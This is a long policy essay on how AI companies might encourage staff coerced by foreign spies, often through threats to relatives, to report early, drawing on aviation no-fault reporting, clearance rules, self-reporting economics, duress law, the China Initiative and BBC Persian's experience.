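Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence at Harvard, doubts that knowledge protects people once they are attached to someone. A target may know all about honey traps, he told the Los Angeles Times, "while believing that this particular relationship is genuine". He recommends making it easier to report an approach or a mistake early, before fear of exposure gives the other side leverage. He also recommends limiting access so that a company does not depend on everyone's private judgment. His view is an opinion rather than a measured result, but it suggests that a briefing is most useful if it gets people to report early. Companies could judge their training by whether it does so.

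### The missing advice on relatives

Nearly all the advice that newspapers have described concerns strangers who want to seduce or bribe employees or draw information out of them. None of it concerns threats to relatives, though the companies may cover the subject in sessions that newspapers haven't described. Anthropic came closest when it warned, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to Constantin. But the filing was for investors, and Constantin does not say what kind of pressure Anthropic meant.

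Mira could follow all the published advice and still get the Sunday call in which her mother repeats the officers' question. She has no reason to distrust her mother, and she would not learn from the playground story that she should report the call.

A company could fix this by adding a scenario based on such a call. The trainer would tell staff to report such a call even if nobody has made a threat or a demand, and not to discuss it further on the phone, because the police may be listening. Everyone should hear this, including the colleague from Ohio, since Mira may mention the call to him first.

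## No-fault reporting in aviation as a model for amnesty

A pilot in the United States who breaks a safety rule by mistake can report it to NASA and usually avoid punishment through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a well-known example of no-fault reporting. An AI company could borrow much of this system for employees whom a spy has approached or threatened. The system is a poor fit for an employee like Mira once she has handed something over, when she would need an amnesty.

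### How the aviation scheme works

In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a Virginia mountain on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground, but United had warned only its own pilots. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, aviation's no-fault reporting scheme grew out of the investigation of the crash, which revealed how little information the different parts of the aviation system shared.

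The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started its reporting program in April 1975. Pilots had a reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so a few months later the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the system, and NASA runs it.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Suppose a pilot climbs above the altitude a controller gave her. She reports it to NASA on a form that includes a strip with her name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish her. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's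 confidentiality in more than 45 years of NASA management, though it is vouching for its own program.

The FAA might still hear about the climb from the controller. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip to prove that she reported it. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
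- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She delivered or mailed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality doesn't cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still on them. NASA tells people not to send it such reports.

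On an early form, the FAA allowed only five days to file a report but promised not to discipline "any person involved" in the incident, with exceptions such as recklessness, crime and accidents. Today's waiver protects only the person who files. When the FAA wanted to change the terms in 1979, critics warned Congress that removing immunity would make flying less safe.

Pilots value the waiver. In AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, a lawyer for the association's legal-services plan recommends these reports to anyone who will listen, because the waiver can keep a pilot flying. This suggests that a promise of leniency can get people to report honest mistakes, but it isn't evidence that a similar promise would get someone whose parents are in danger to come forward.

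### What an AI company could copy

Sending reports to a separate organization is the most useful feature, and no in-house security team can offer it. AI companies could jointly fund an outside office to take reports of approaches and threats, remove the names, and warn every company when the same "consultant" contacts staff at several of them. The stamped strip is also worth copying. If Mira has dated proof that she reported the police visit on Monday, the company can't later accuse her of hiding it.

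Removing names would protect Mira less than it protects a pilot. Many pilots fly the same routes and make the same mistakes, but a company may have only one researcher from her country who works on training methods. The office would have to leave out her country and specialty, the details that other companies would find most useful.

Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the FAA, the employer and usually a third party, such as the employees' union, agree on how to handle employees' reports. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programs at 262 operators, for mechanics and flight attendants as well as pilots. An AI company could make a similar agreement with the FBI and representatives of its staff. It could set out in advance how the FBI would treat people who report threats, though the FBI does not decide whom to prosecute.

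If Mira has already copied a file for the coercer, she does not meet the first two of the FAA's conditions, because she acted deliberately and probably committed a crime. A scheme that copied the aviation rules exactly would send her name to the Justice Department.

### The duty to report under a security clearance

Americans who hold security clearances work under nearly the opposite arrangement. They must report many foreign contacts, and they can lose their clearance if they don't. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, or SEAD 3 (Security Executive Agent, 2017), sets these rules for everyone with access to classified information or in a sensitive government position, including contractors. The Director of National Intelligence serves as the Security Executive Agent.

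These people must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or obligation, and attempts to obtain protected information through blackmail or coercion. They should do so as soon as possible. DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry* confirms that company staff at both the Secret and Top Secret levels must report coercion. A report of attempted coercion should cover who made the attempt, how they made it, what information they wanted and the current situation. A form covering the same points would work well for an AI company.

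If Mira held a clearance, she would have to report her relationship with her parents, assuming they are not US citizens. After the first report, she would only have to report significant changes in the contact, and a visit from the police would surely count as one.

A universal duty does help her, because reporting an attempt at coercion looks less like a confession when everyone must do it. But the directive contains no promise of immunity, and agencies must share relevant reports with security officials or law enforcement where appropriate. If information could lead to someone losing their clearance, agencies must also share it with other agencies that have a direct interest in that person. Clearance holders must also report colleagues for signs such as unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse or mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets. Someone who fears for her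 parents and has begun to drink could reasonably conclude that it is safest to act as if nothing is wrong.

An AI company without classified contracts could write the duty to report threats into its employment contracts and promise that the report itself will never count against the employee. Employees would then have a stronger incentive to report, because silence would breach their contract and they would have less to fear from reporting.

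### When a wrongdoer reports

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how these two costs interact. In their model, a person gains some benefit *b* from a harmful act. The authorities investigate each person with probability *p* and impose a penalty *s* on anyone they find to have done it. Someone who confesses pays a smaller penalty *r* for certain, and the authorities don't investigate them. If people care only about the expected penalty, a wrongdoer confesses when

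r ≤ p × s.

Suppose an engineer has sold a secret. If he stays silent, he has a 20 percent chance of being caught and receiving a penalty of ten units, so his expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units. He will confess if the penalty for confessing is two units or less. If the company dismisses everyone who confesses, and he counts dismissal as five units, he will keep quiet.

Leniency for people who confess need not encourage wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer who sells a secret and doesn't confess faces an expected penalty of two units. If the company also sets the penalty for confessing at two, an engineer who would gain three from the sale still sells, and one who would gain only one still doesn't. The company saves the cost of investigating people who come forward. But if it cuts the penalty for confessing to one, anyone who would gain between one and two units now has a reason to sell.

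Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual penalties for people who confessed were often too high, because authorities reduced them only modestly even when the chance of catching someone was well below 100 percent. They suggested that employers could apply the same reasoning to staff who admit to drug use or petty theft. They also noted that an early report can limit the damage, as when a company reveals a toxic spill. If Mira reports early, her company can keep her from having to copy another file, even though it can't get back the one she already copied.

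### Adding the threat to relatives

Kaplow and Shavell's wrongdoer has nobody else to worry about. For Mira, the decision also depends on how reporting would change the danger to her parents. Let *H* be the harm to them, measured in the same units as her own punishment. If reporting raises the chance of that harm by an amount *d*, she confesses only when

r ≤ p × s − d × H.

Suppose a coerced researcher has complied once, and harm to her parents would be as bad for her as fifty units of punishment. She thinks the coercer is 4 percent likely to hurt them if she stays silent and 10 percent likely if she reports. Reporting therefore adds 0.06 × 50 = 3 units of expected harm, more than the two units of punishment she expects if she stays silent. Even with a complete amnesty, she would need help worth at least one unit to make reporting worthwhile.

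| Mira's situation | Expected penalty for silence | Added harm to parents from reporting | Highest penalty at which she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat to her parents | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Reporting raises their risk from 4% to 10% | 2.0 | 3.0 | None: amnesty falls short by 1.0 |
| Discreet handling keeps the rise to 5% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| She expects five deliveries, with the rise to 10% | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

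These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company should address more than punishment. Discretion makes a bigger difference in the third row than complete amnesty does in the second. Discretion could mean telling only a few people about the report and not suddenly removing Mira from her project, since the coercer might notice a leak or a change in her access.

The last row covers repeated demands. If each of five deliveries has an independent 20 percent chance of detection, her chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A briefing that explains how one demand leads to another could therefore make her more willing to report. But frightened people may not think five deliveries ahead, and some will convince themselves that there won't be a second.

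A harsher penalty for silence would also make reporting more attractive in theory, but it would make the coercer's threats more frightening. Once Mira has complied, he can threaten to expose her himself, and she has more to fear if the prison sentence is longer, especially if she doesn't believe the company would treat a confession leniently.

### Three people who might report

The first person has only been approached. He met the consultant, answered a few harmless questions and felt uneasy. A company can promise not to discipline him, note the report in his performance file or reduce his access for reporting this. It gives up very little by making that promise. If he broke a minor rule by talking about work, the company should forgive that too, because hearing about the consultant early matters more than enforcing the rule.

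The second has received a threat and refused to comply. She has done nothing wrong, so the expected penalty for silence is zero, and by Kaplow and Shavell's rule even a small drawback to reporting, such as being taken off an interesting project "for her own protection", could keep her quiet. The company should promise to protect her pay and standing and to discuss any change in her access with her first, though it can't promise that her parents will be safe. It should also admit in advance that it may sometimes have to limit her access while the threat lasts. The fairest way to limit access is to change the procedure for everyone in her role, for example by requiring a second person to approve copies of certain files.

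The third person has already complied. The company can promise not to fire her if she reports promptly and fully, to pay for a lawyer of her own choosing and to tell prosecutors that she came forward. It could also promise not to sue her. She needs her own lawyer because the company's lawyers work for the company, which can decide to hand over what she tells them. The company should explain this to her before she confesses.

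### Why the employer cannot bind prosecutors

If Mira steals a trade secret, the company is the victim, but the federal government decides whether to charge her. It can charge her even if the company has forgiven her and would prefer to avoid the publicity. It can also subpoena the company's records and staff. The company therefore can't promise that her confession will stay secret, and it could get into legal trouble itself if it helped her conceal a crime.

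Prosecutors can agree in writing not to charge someone, or ask a court to order immunity for a person's testimony. A written agreement often binds only the office that signed it. Mira's lawyer could describe the facts to prosecutors without naming her and ask what they would offer. Immigration officials might also use a confession against a colleague on a visa, and the company has no power over them either.

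The company's own interests may also conflict with Mira's. Some technology falls under US export controls, and giving it to a foreign government without a license can be an offense by both the employee and the firm. The Commerce Department reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose violations before the government learns of them from another source. The department asks the company to identify the people involved, and can still refer the case to the Justice Department. The company could therefore get a lighter penalty by giving the government Mira's name. It should tell her this before she talks.

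### The duress defense and distant threats

If prosecutors charged Mira, she could argue that she acted under duress. US federal courts generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury to the defendant or a relative, a well-grounded fear that the coercer will carry it out, and no reasonable way to avoid the harm except by committing the crime. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must normally prove that duress is more likely than not. The defendant in that case said she had bought guns illegally because her boyfriend threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters. The jury had convicted her, and the Court upheld the conviction.

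Mira's situation fits the defense poorly. The police asked her mother a question about her work, and nobody stated a threat. If the implied threat is that her parents will lose their pensions or spend a month in jail, that harm may not count as serious injury. Weeks might pass between the demand and the delivery, and prosecutors would ask why she did not call the FBI. She would answer, correctly, that the FBI can't protect two people in a foreign town, but a judge might still consider the call a reasonable alternative.

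One appeals court has been more sympathetic to someone in a similar position. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a Colombian taxi driver had carried cocaine to the United States in his stomach after traffickers threatened his wife and small child. The trial judge had refused to let him argue duress, reasoning that the threat wasn't immediate and that he could have escaped it. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled that a jury should have heard his account. The traffickers had told him they would watch him throughout the trip, and he believed they had corrupted the police in Bogotá.

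The decision gives Mira an argument, especially if she can show that the coercer was closely watching her family. But it only entitled the driver to present his defense, and Mira, at her desk in San Francisco, would have had more time to seek help. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, would help her more on timing because it does not require the danger to be imminent. Its test is whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted the threat. It still requires a threat of unlawful force, though, and federal courts generally apply a different test.

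The defense could also give her a reason to report early. Dated records of what her mother told her would make her fear easier to prove, and the longer she waits after a delivery, the harder it is to argue that she had no alternative. A lawyer could explain this to her but not honestly tell her that the defense would succeed.

Chinese law, at least on paper, is more generous to a coerced spy. *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a scholar named Li whom the authorities absolved of liability for spying for a foreign service. Under China's Counter-Espionage Law, people whom a foreign organization coerced or induced abroad may escape liability if they promptly tell a Chinese embassy or consulate, or honestly disclose the facts when they return, which they can do through their employer. The exemption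 is not guaranteed, and the story comes from the security ministry, which had a reason to make reporting look safe. Still, US law has no obvious equivalent that an AI company could show to Mira.

### The amnesty that the Justice Department considered

In January 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that senior Justice Department officials had discussed a formal amnesty for a less serious problem, academics' failure to disclose foreign funding. The officials had circulated a draft proposal to let academics disclose past funding without fear of punishment. At the time, the department was prosecuting academics for hiding ties to Chinese institutions. Churchill, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, described the plan as part of an effort to find out how much overseas funding researchers had received.

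The ASBMB (2021), a society of biochemists and molecular biologists, supported the idea because it would let scientists correct honest mistakes. Eight Republican senators opposed it in a letter to the attorney general (Rubio, Cornyn and colleagues, 2021), arguing that it could undermine ongoing criminal cases and encourage future researchers to break the law. They also complained that the department had not consulted Congress or properly consulted the inspectors general who investigate grant fraud. According to The Washington Times (2021), National Institutes of Health officials had told Congress a month earlier that more than 500 federally funded scientists were under investigation over possible foreign influence.

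The biochemists seem to have had in mind a professor who had filled in a form wrongly, while the senators wrote of people who "broke federal law to steal" publicly funded research. The senators' description went well beyond the reported proposal, which was about undisclosed funding. Their concern about future researchers is more persuasive. An amnesty limited to past conduct should not make new offenses less risky, unless people expect the government to offer another one later.

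The senators expected the program to begin within weeks, but the department appears never to have announced it. In January 2022 the White House published guidance for science agencies on what researchers must disclose when they apply for grants. According to *White House Clarifies Disclosure Requirements for R&D Funding* (Ambrose, 2022), agencies should encourage researchers to correct their disclosures and consider any corrections when deciding on a penalty. The guidance did not cover criminal cases.

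The Justice Department went a little further the following month. Matt Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said that if researchers voluntarily corrected past omissions and resolved the related administrative inquiries, this would "counsel against a criminal prosecution" (Ambrose 2022, *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*). He was describing how prosecutors would use their discretion, so a researcher couldn't rely on his statement as she could on a signed agreement. It also concerned missing disclosures rather than stolen files. An AI company that wants firmer protection for coerced staff would have to persuade the department to publish a policy for them.

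### Late and false confessions

The obvious objection to an amnesty is that people will abuse it. An engineer could sell secrets for a year, notice that investigators were asking about him, and then confess, falsely claiming that someone had threatened his mother.

Kaplow and Shavell deal with late confessions by making the discount depend on how likely the person was to get caught. With a 20 percent chance of detection, a ten-unit penalty should fall by eight units to two. Once investigators have found the copied files and the chance has risen to 90 percent, the penalty should fall by only one unit. An engineer who waits until the last moment would then gain almost nothing by confessing. The aviation scheme's ten-day limit is simpler, but a pilot who misses it loses the waiver and has less reason to report. Mira may need longer than ten days to find out whether her parents can leave the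 country. A company could guarantee the best terms for a month and smaller discounts after that, as long as it did not already know what she had done.

The coercer could also exploit a generous amnesty. He might tell Mira that if she copies the file once and confesses the next day, the company will forgive her and he will leave her parents alone. The company should therefore be more lenient with people who report before delivering anything. They should lose nothing, while people who report afterwards might keep their jobs but lose access to sensitive files for a time. If that penalty is too harsh, though, someone who has delivered once will stay silent and deliver again.

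False stories about threats abroad are harder to deal with because they are hard to check. The company can make them less useful by basing leniency mainly on how early and fully a person confesses, much less on why they did it. The engineer would then gain little by inventing a threat to his mother. The company should also make him repay whatever he received, a rule that would take away a well-paid seller's profit but cost Mira only the consultant's fee. Before it spends large sums moving someone's relatives, the company can reasonably ask for messages, call records or the names of others who know about the threat, but it should not demand proof before it listens.

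Some people will confess only to the smaller offense. Mira might admit to the paid call and leave out the file. In a version of their model with offenses of differing seriousness, Kaplow and Shavell found that the authorities should investigate people who admit to nothing most often, some of those who admit to minor offenses, and none of those who admit to the worst. An AI company would have to investigate even that last group, because it would need to know exactly what information had got out. But it could limit its promise to what Mira discloses and let her correct her account within a few days, since a frightened person may not tell the whole story the first time.

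## The China Initiative and scientists' willingness to report

A promise not to punish people who come forward does little good if they don't believe it. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, gave many scientists of Chinese origin reason to doubt such a promise. The department set it up to stop economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government. By the time it ended, many scientists with relatives in China feared the officials they would have to call if Beijing threatened those relatives.

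### From espionage to grant forms

Prosecutors grouped existing kinds of cases under the name "China Initiative", which created no new crime. In a fact sheet, the Department of Justice linked the initiative to a "strategic priority of countering Chinese national security threats". William Evanina, a former head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said the department chose the name because 92 percent of its investigations in this area involved China, according to the National Academies' workshop record, *Law Enforcement Agency Responses* (2025).

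Most of the university cases were about paperwork. Professors who apply for federal grants have to declare certain foreign posts and funding, and prosecutors can treat an omission as fraud. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the Justice Department had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen of them.

None of the professors whose cases Rowe examined for the William & Mary Law Review was charged with economic espionage, though almost all were convicted of some crime. The China Project's *U.S. drops ‘China Initiative’ case against MIT professor* (2022) reports that prosecutors across the whole initiative mainly charged people over disclosure failures rather than spying.

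### The case against Gang Chen

On January 14, 2021, the government arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT who came from China and had been a US citizen since 2000. The Department of Justice alleged that he concealed advisory roles for the Chinese government when he obtained an Energy Department grant, and that he left a Chinese bank account off a tax return. His lab closed and his research group dispersed.

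The grant charges depended on whether Chen had been required to disclose the roles. About a year after the arrest, an Energy Department official told prosecutors that the agency did not believe he had been required to, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*. Prosecutors could have settled this question before arresting him. They dropped all charges on January 20, 2022, and US attorney Rachael Rollins said her office could "no longer meet our burden of proof at trial", according to Chemistry World.

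Punishing people who hide foreign ties can encourage others to disclose theirs only if people who follow the rules are safe. But Chen lost a year to a prosecution over a form that had not required the information. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that it was safest to avoid federal grants altogether.

### How afraid Chinese-American scientists were

For a 2023 study in PNAS, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American researchers at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Within that 45 percent, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 percent worried that working with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion. Of all respondents, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, though 89 percent wanted to contribute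 to its leadership in science.

The figures probably overstate the fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's case, sent the survey through its members and 11 professional associations. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. Xie and colleagues warn that scientists who felt harmed by the initiative were more likely to respond, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose and may have answered accordingly. Engineers and computer scientists, who were more fearful than most, made up 35 percent of the sample but only 18 percent of a comparable group in census data. The published figure of 72 percent who did not feel safe combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure.

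Still, a University of Michigan survey with a known response rate of 32 percent found similar levels of fear. The two surveys' results differed much more on retaliation against relatives, partly because their questions about it were different.

| | Xie and colleagues: 1,304 faculty nationwide | University of Michigan: 295 faculty at five universities |
|---|---|---|
| Felt unsafe | 51% | 59% |
| Unsure | 21% | 12% |
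| Reason: US government investigations | 67% | 56% |
| Reason: retaliation against family, friends or collaborators | 37% (by the US or Chinese government) | 11% (by the Chinese government) |
| Reason: others might report what they say or do | 31% (to the US or Chinese government) | 8% (other Chinese people, to the Chinese government) |

Some of the 37 percent may have been thinking of the US government, so the share who feared that the Chinese government would punish their relatives could be much closer to the Michigan figure. Either way, respondents mentioned American investigators far more often than retaliation. The surveys also covered academics rather than company staff, and Xie and colleagues left out the few respondents who worked in industry.

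### Trust in the employer and trust in the authorities

A scientist may trust an employer and still fear the government. MIT paid Chen's legal fees, and more than 200 of its faculty signed a letter attacking his arrest. A colleague who received a threat from abroad might well have reported it to the university but not to the FBI.

The survey also suggests that employers can ask about foreign ties without frightening everyone away. In the previous two years, institutions had asked 42 percent of respondents about their disclosures. After adjusting for other factors, Xie and colleagues found no significant link between being asked and wanting to avoid grants or leave the country. By contrast, scientists who were afraid of conducting research had about four times the odds of wanting to avoid grants. These results are correlational, so they don't prove that the questions were harmless, but they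 fit the idea that people fear the questions less than what someone might do with the answers.

Employers can lose their staff's trust by discouraging work they used to encourage. Of the respondents who answered a question about the period before 2018, 80 percent said their university had encouraged collaboration in China. Only 3 percent said it still did. An AI company could make the same mistake by encouraging its researchers to write papers with old classmates in Beijing, then treating those papers as a warning sign two years later. It should tell staff when the rules change and promise not to hold previously permitted contacts against them.

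The two kinds of trust are also connected, because employers pass information to the authorities. Evanina told the workshop that the FBI does not search for cases or target ethnic groups, but opens investigations when universities send it information. He meant this as reassurance, but a scientist could take it to mean that telling the university is the same as telling the FBI.

Charles Durant, who works in counterintelligence at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed having a "trusted security partner" with a security clearance work among researchers and warn them of risks. At an AI company, Mira might find it easier to talk to such a person than to an agent she has never met.

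### Why a threatened researcher might stay silent

A researcher who reports a threat may become a suspect. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes a stereotype of Asian people in the United States as highly competent but cold, untrustworthy and immoral. If Mira came from China and reported that police had asked her mother about her work, a coworker who held that stereotype might wonder what Mira had already told the police. If the colleague in Ohio made the same report, he would probably get sympathy.

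She may also fear for her career. Victor Shih, a China scholar at UC San Diego, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese employees of California companies feel targeted, and that some complain that they have missed promotions because of suspicion. These are complaints rather than measured losses, but a manager can pass someone over without giving the reason. A company that promises to protect people who report should have someone outside their team compare their later ratings, projects and promotions with those of similar colleagues.

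A leak could be worse than either, because it could tell the coercer that Mira has asked for help. The FBI has had trouble keeping secrets from Beijing. In 2001 it opened an inquiry into whether Katrina Leung, its informant on China, was working for the Chinese government. It found that she was in a sexual relationship with the agent who had handled her for 18 years, and that officials had known of several signs that she was giving China classified information. Leung pleaded guilty to lesser charges, so no court found that she was a spy. Someone deciding whether to trust the FBI with her parents' safety could still find the case alarming.

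An employee on a work visa who loses their job can also lose the right to stay in the country. Suppose one of Mira's colleagues comes from her hometown and has an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers. If the company dismisses him, he generally has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor him, change his immigration status or leave. Going home could put him within reach of the officers who questioned his parents. He therefore has more to lose than Mira if the company handles his report badly, even if they have done the same thing.

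A company can reduce this risk considerably. It could promise to keep him employed while it looks into a threat, to give him other work if it has to limit his access, and not to withdraw its support for his green card because he reported. It should also pay for an immigration lawyer who represents him. Xie and colleagues did not test immigration status as a factor, so their survey does not measure how much visas affect people's fear.

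### The case for prosecution

Security officials had good reasons to worry about China. In November 2021, the Department of Justice (2021) stated that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of trade-secret theft cases had some link to China. These figures are a reason to pay particular attention to China, but they don't justify charging professors over grant forms. Durant also said that foreign researchers often can't refuse when their home country's police or security services tell them to collect information. If he is right, some of the suspects may also have been victims of coercion.

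Officials also had a reason to look at undisclosed ties. Tromblay writes that China started its Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to attract scientists and their research, and that economic espionage was a significant part of it. A second salary from a Chinese university gives a researcher a motive to share work, and hiding the salary gives a coercer something to expose. Espionage can be hard to prove, especially when someone carries the information in their head, so failing to disclose the salary on a form may be the only offense that prosecutors can prove to a jury.

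Even if an undisclosed foreign post is a real warning sign, most researchers who have one may not be passing on secrets. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 researchers pass on secrets, and that 4 of those 5 hide a foreign post. If 100 honest researchers also leave a post off a form because they forgot it or misunderstood the question, then only 4 of the 104 people with an undisclosed post, about 4 percent, are passing on secrets. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, an employer should begin by asking the researcher about the omission.

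Some people who wanted a tougher policy also disliked the focus on criminal cases. Stoff (2025), who founded a research security nonprofit, told the Senate that this focus overlooked most of the threat because China's methods often don't involve espionage or intellectual property theft. Prosecutors can't do much about arrangements that harm American research but are legal.

It is harder to tell how much bias affected the prosecutions. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found disparities suggesting that the Justice Department may prosecute innocent Asian people far more often than innocent people of other races. But the data could not rule out that Chinese Americans were committing three times as much espionage as before 2009.

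Matt Olsen of the National Security Division ended the initiative on February 23, 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended the department's motives but said that grouping cases under the China label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to those cases. He said his division would now supervise academic cases closely and consider whether an omission was intentional, whether it mattered and whether it affected national or economic security. Evanina believes the initiative continues under another name.

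### Claims of spies inside AI companies

In October 2026, similar suspicions fell on AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that he was 90 percent sure China had spies at both. World Journal reported that he presented no evidence. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he said staff talked about the possibility of spies, sometimes as a joke. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3.

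Coxon could easily be right that there are spies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that he assumed spies had already obtained sensitive information from AI companies, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. But Triolo's criticism is fair, because Coxon made a frightening claim about an industry with a large Chinese workforce, and nobody could check it. World Journal cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States came from China, slightly more than the share who were American.

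Coxon rejected stereotypes about Chinese people and said he did not want a witch hunt, though he also expected a ban on hiring Chinese citizens. When Bet-David brought up an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider the man a spy. He was 90 percent sure that the companies had spies, which is different from being 90 percent sure that any particular employee is one. If a company had three spies, all among its 1,000 Chinese employees, anyone who suspected all 1,000 would be wrong about 997 of them.

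His claim could also discourage people from reporting threats. If Mira believes there are spies at her company, she may fear that one of them will see her report. This is another reason to let very few people read it.

Shih's warning about a witch hunt is more useful because he takes both spying and the loss of innocent scientists seriously. In November 2026 he said that California's large Chinese population makes it easier for spies to hide. He also said that the exodus he fears had already begun to some extent, and that the scientists who leave could help China develop technology that replaces America's.

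Data from scientific papers offer some support for this. Xie and colleagues counted US-trained Chinese scientists who switched from an American to a Chinese institution on their papers. In engineering and computer science, the annual number rose by 42 percent between 2014 and 2018, from 138 to 196, and by 52 percent over the next three years, to 298. The number was already rising before the initiative, and better jobs in China or the pandemic may explain some of the later increase.

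### Whether trust changes reporting

Olsen said in his speech that losing trust could harm national security by "alienating us from the people we serve", including the communities that China's government targets. He had a strong example in the Fox Hunt case, in which prosecutors alleged that Chinese agents threatened a man's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would suffer if he did not return to China. Someone in that position needs to feel able to call the FBI. But Olsen gave no data showing that people who distrust the department report fewer threats.

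The surveys don't show this either. Xie and colleagues reported whether scientists were afraid and whether they wanted to leave or avoid grants, but not whether they would tell anyone about an approach by a foreign intelligence service. A scientist who avoids grants might still call the FBI the day a stranger threatened her parents, and one who feels safe in America might stay silent because the police at home had told her to.

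There is better evidence that investigations change other behavior. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* studied the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health into researchers' foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their work had less impact. The 12 scientists interviewed for the study were generally reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and two had lost their funding for several years. People who give up useful research to avoid suspicion would probably also hesitate to report a threat, but this is an inference.

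Evanina said that leads about foreign interference in science and technology had risen by 25 percent since 2020, despite the damage to trust. This doesn't necessarily mean that scientists had become more willing to report threats. The number of agents and attorneys working on these cases had doubled, so there were over a third fewer leads for each of them. Evanina also didn't separate leads from scientists reporting threats from leads from universities reporting scientists. A rise in the second kind could even mean that trust was getting worse.

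According to *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, who became director of the National Institutes of Health in 2023, acknowledged that the government's actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers. She said the agency was working with universities to repair relationships, but some scientists were not convinced. Her statement does not show whether more people would now report a threat.

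An AI company could survey all its staff anonymously, asking whom they would tell if foreign police questioned their parents about their work: a manager, the security team, an outside lawyer, the FBI or nobody. It could repeat the survey after publishing clear terms for people who report threats. It shouldn't break the answers down by nationality in small teams, where a manager could guess who had said "nobody". People don't always do what they say they would, but the answers would at least show whether staff distrust the company, the FBI or both.

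## BBC Persian and help for staff whose relatives are threatened

BBC Persian, the BBC's news service for Iran, has dealt with threats against its employees' relatives since 2009. Its response is documented publicly in more detail than any other employer's response to this kind of pressure. The service broadcasts from London, Iran's government bans it, and many of its journalists have parents, brothers and sisters in Iran. Someone threatening Mira's parents would have much the same means of pressure as Iran, but would want her to keep her job and hand things over, whereas Iran mostly wants the journalists to quit.

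### How Iran put pressure on BBC staff

The harassment began in earnest after BBC Persian launched a television channel in 2009 and covered that year's disputed presidential election. *Written evidence submitted by Ms Julia Harris at BBC World Service (UKI0019)*, given to a British parliamentary committee in April 2020, says it had included arrests, interrogations, confiscated passports and threats to jobs or pensions. Peachey's *Iran steps up harassment of BBC staff over Covid-19 reports* describes what happened to one journalist's family. Officials summoned the father and asked him to make the journalist leave the BBC. Police later stormed the family's house and took the passports of the mother and a brother. The authorities kept another brother from running for the town council and temporarily banned him from teaching at a university.

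In August 2017 a Tehran court barred 152 current and former BBC Persian staff and contributors from financial transactions in Iran, according to Freedex's *UN experts call on Iran to stop intimidation of BBC staff* (2017). They could no longer buy, sell or inherit property there. Iran also began investigating whether their journalism was a crime against national security. Harris wrote that names had since come off the list, often after the person stopped working for BBC Persian, so the freeze put pressure on staff to quit.

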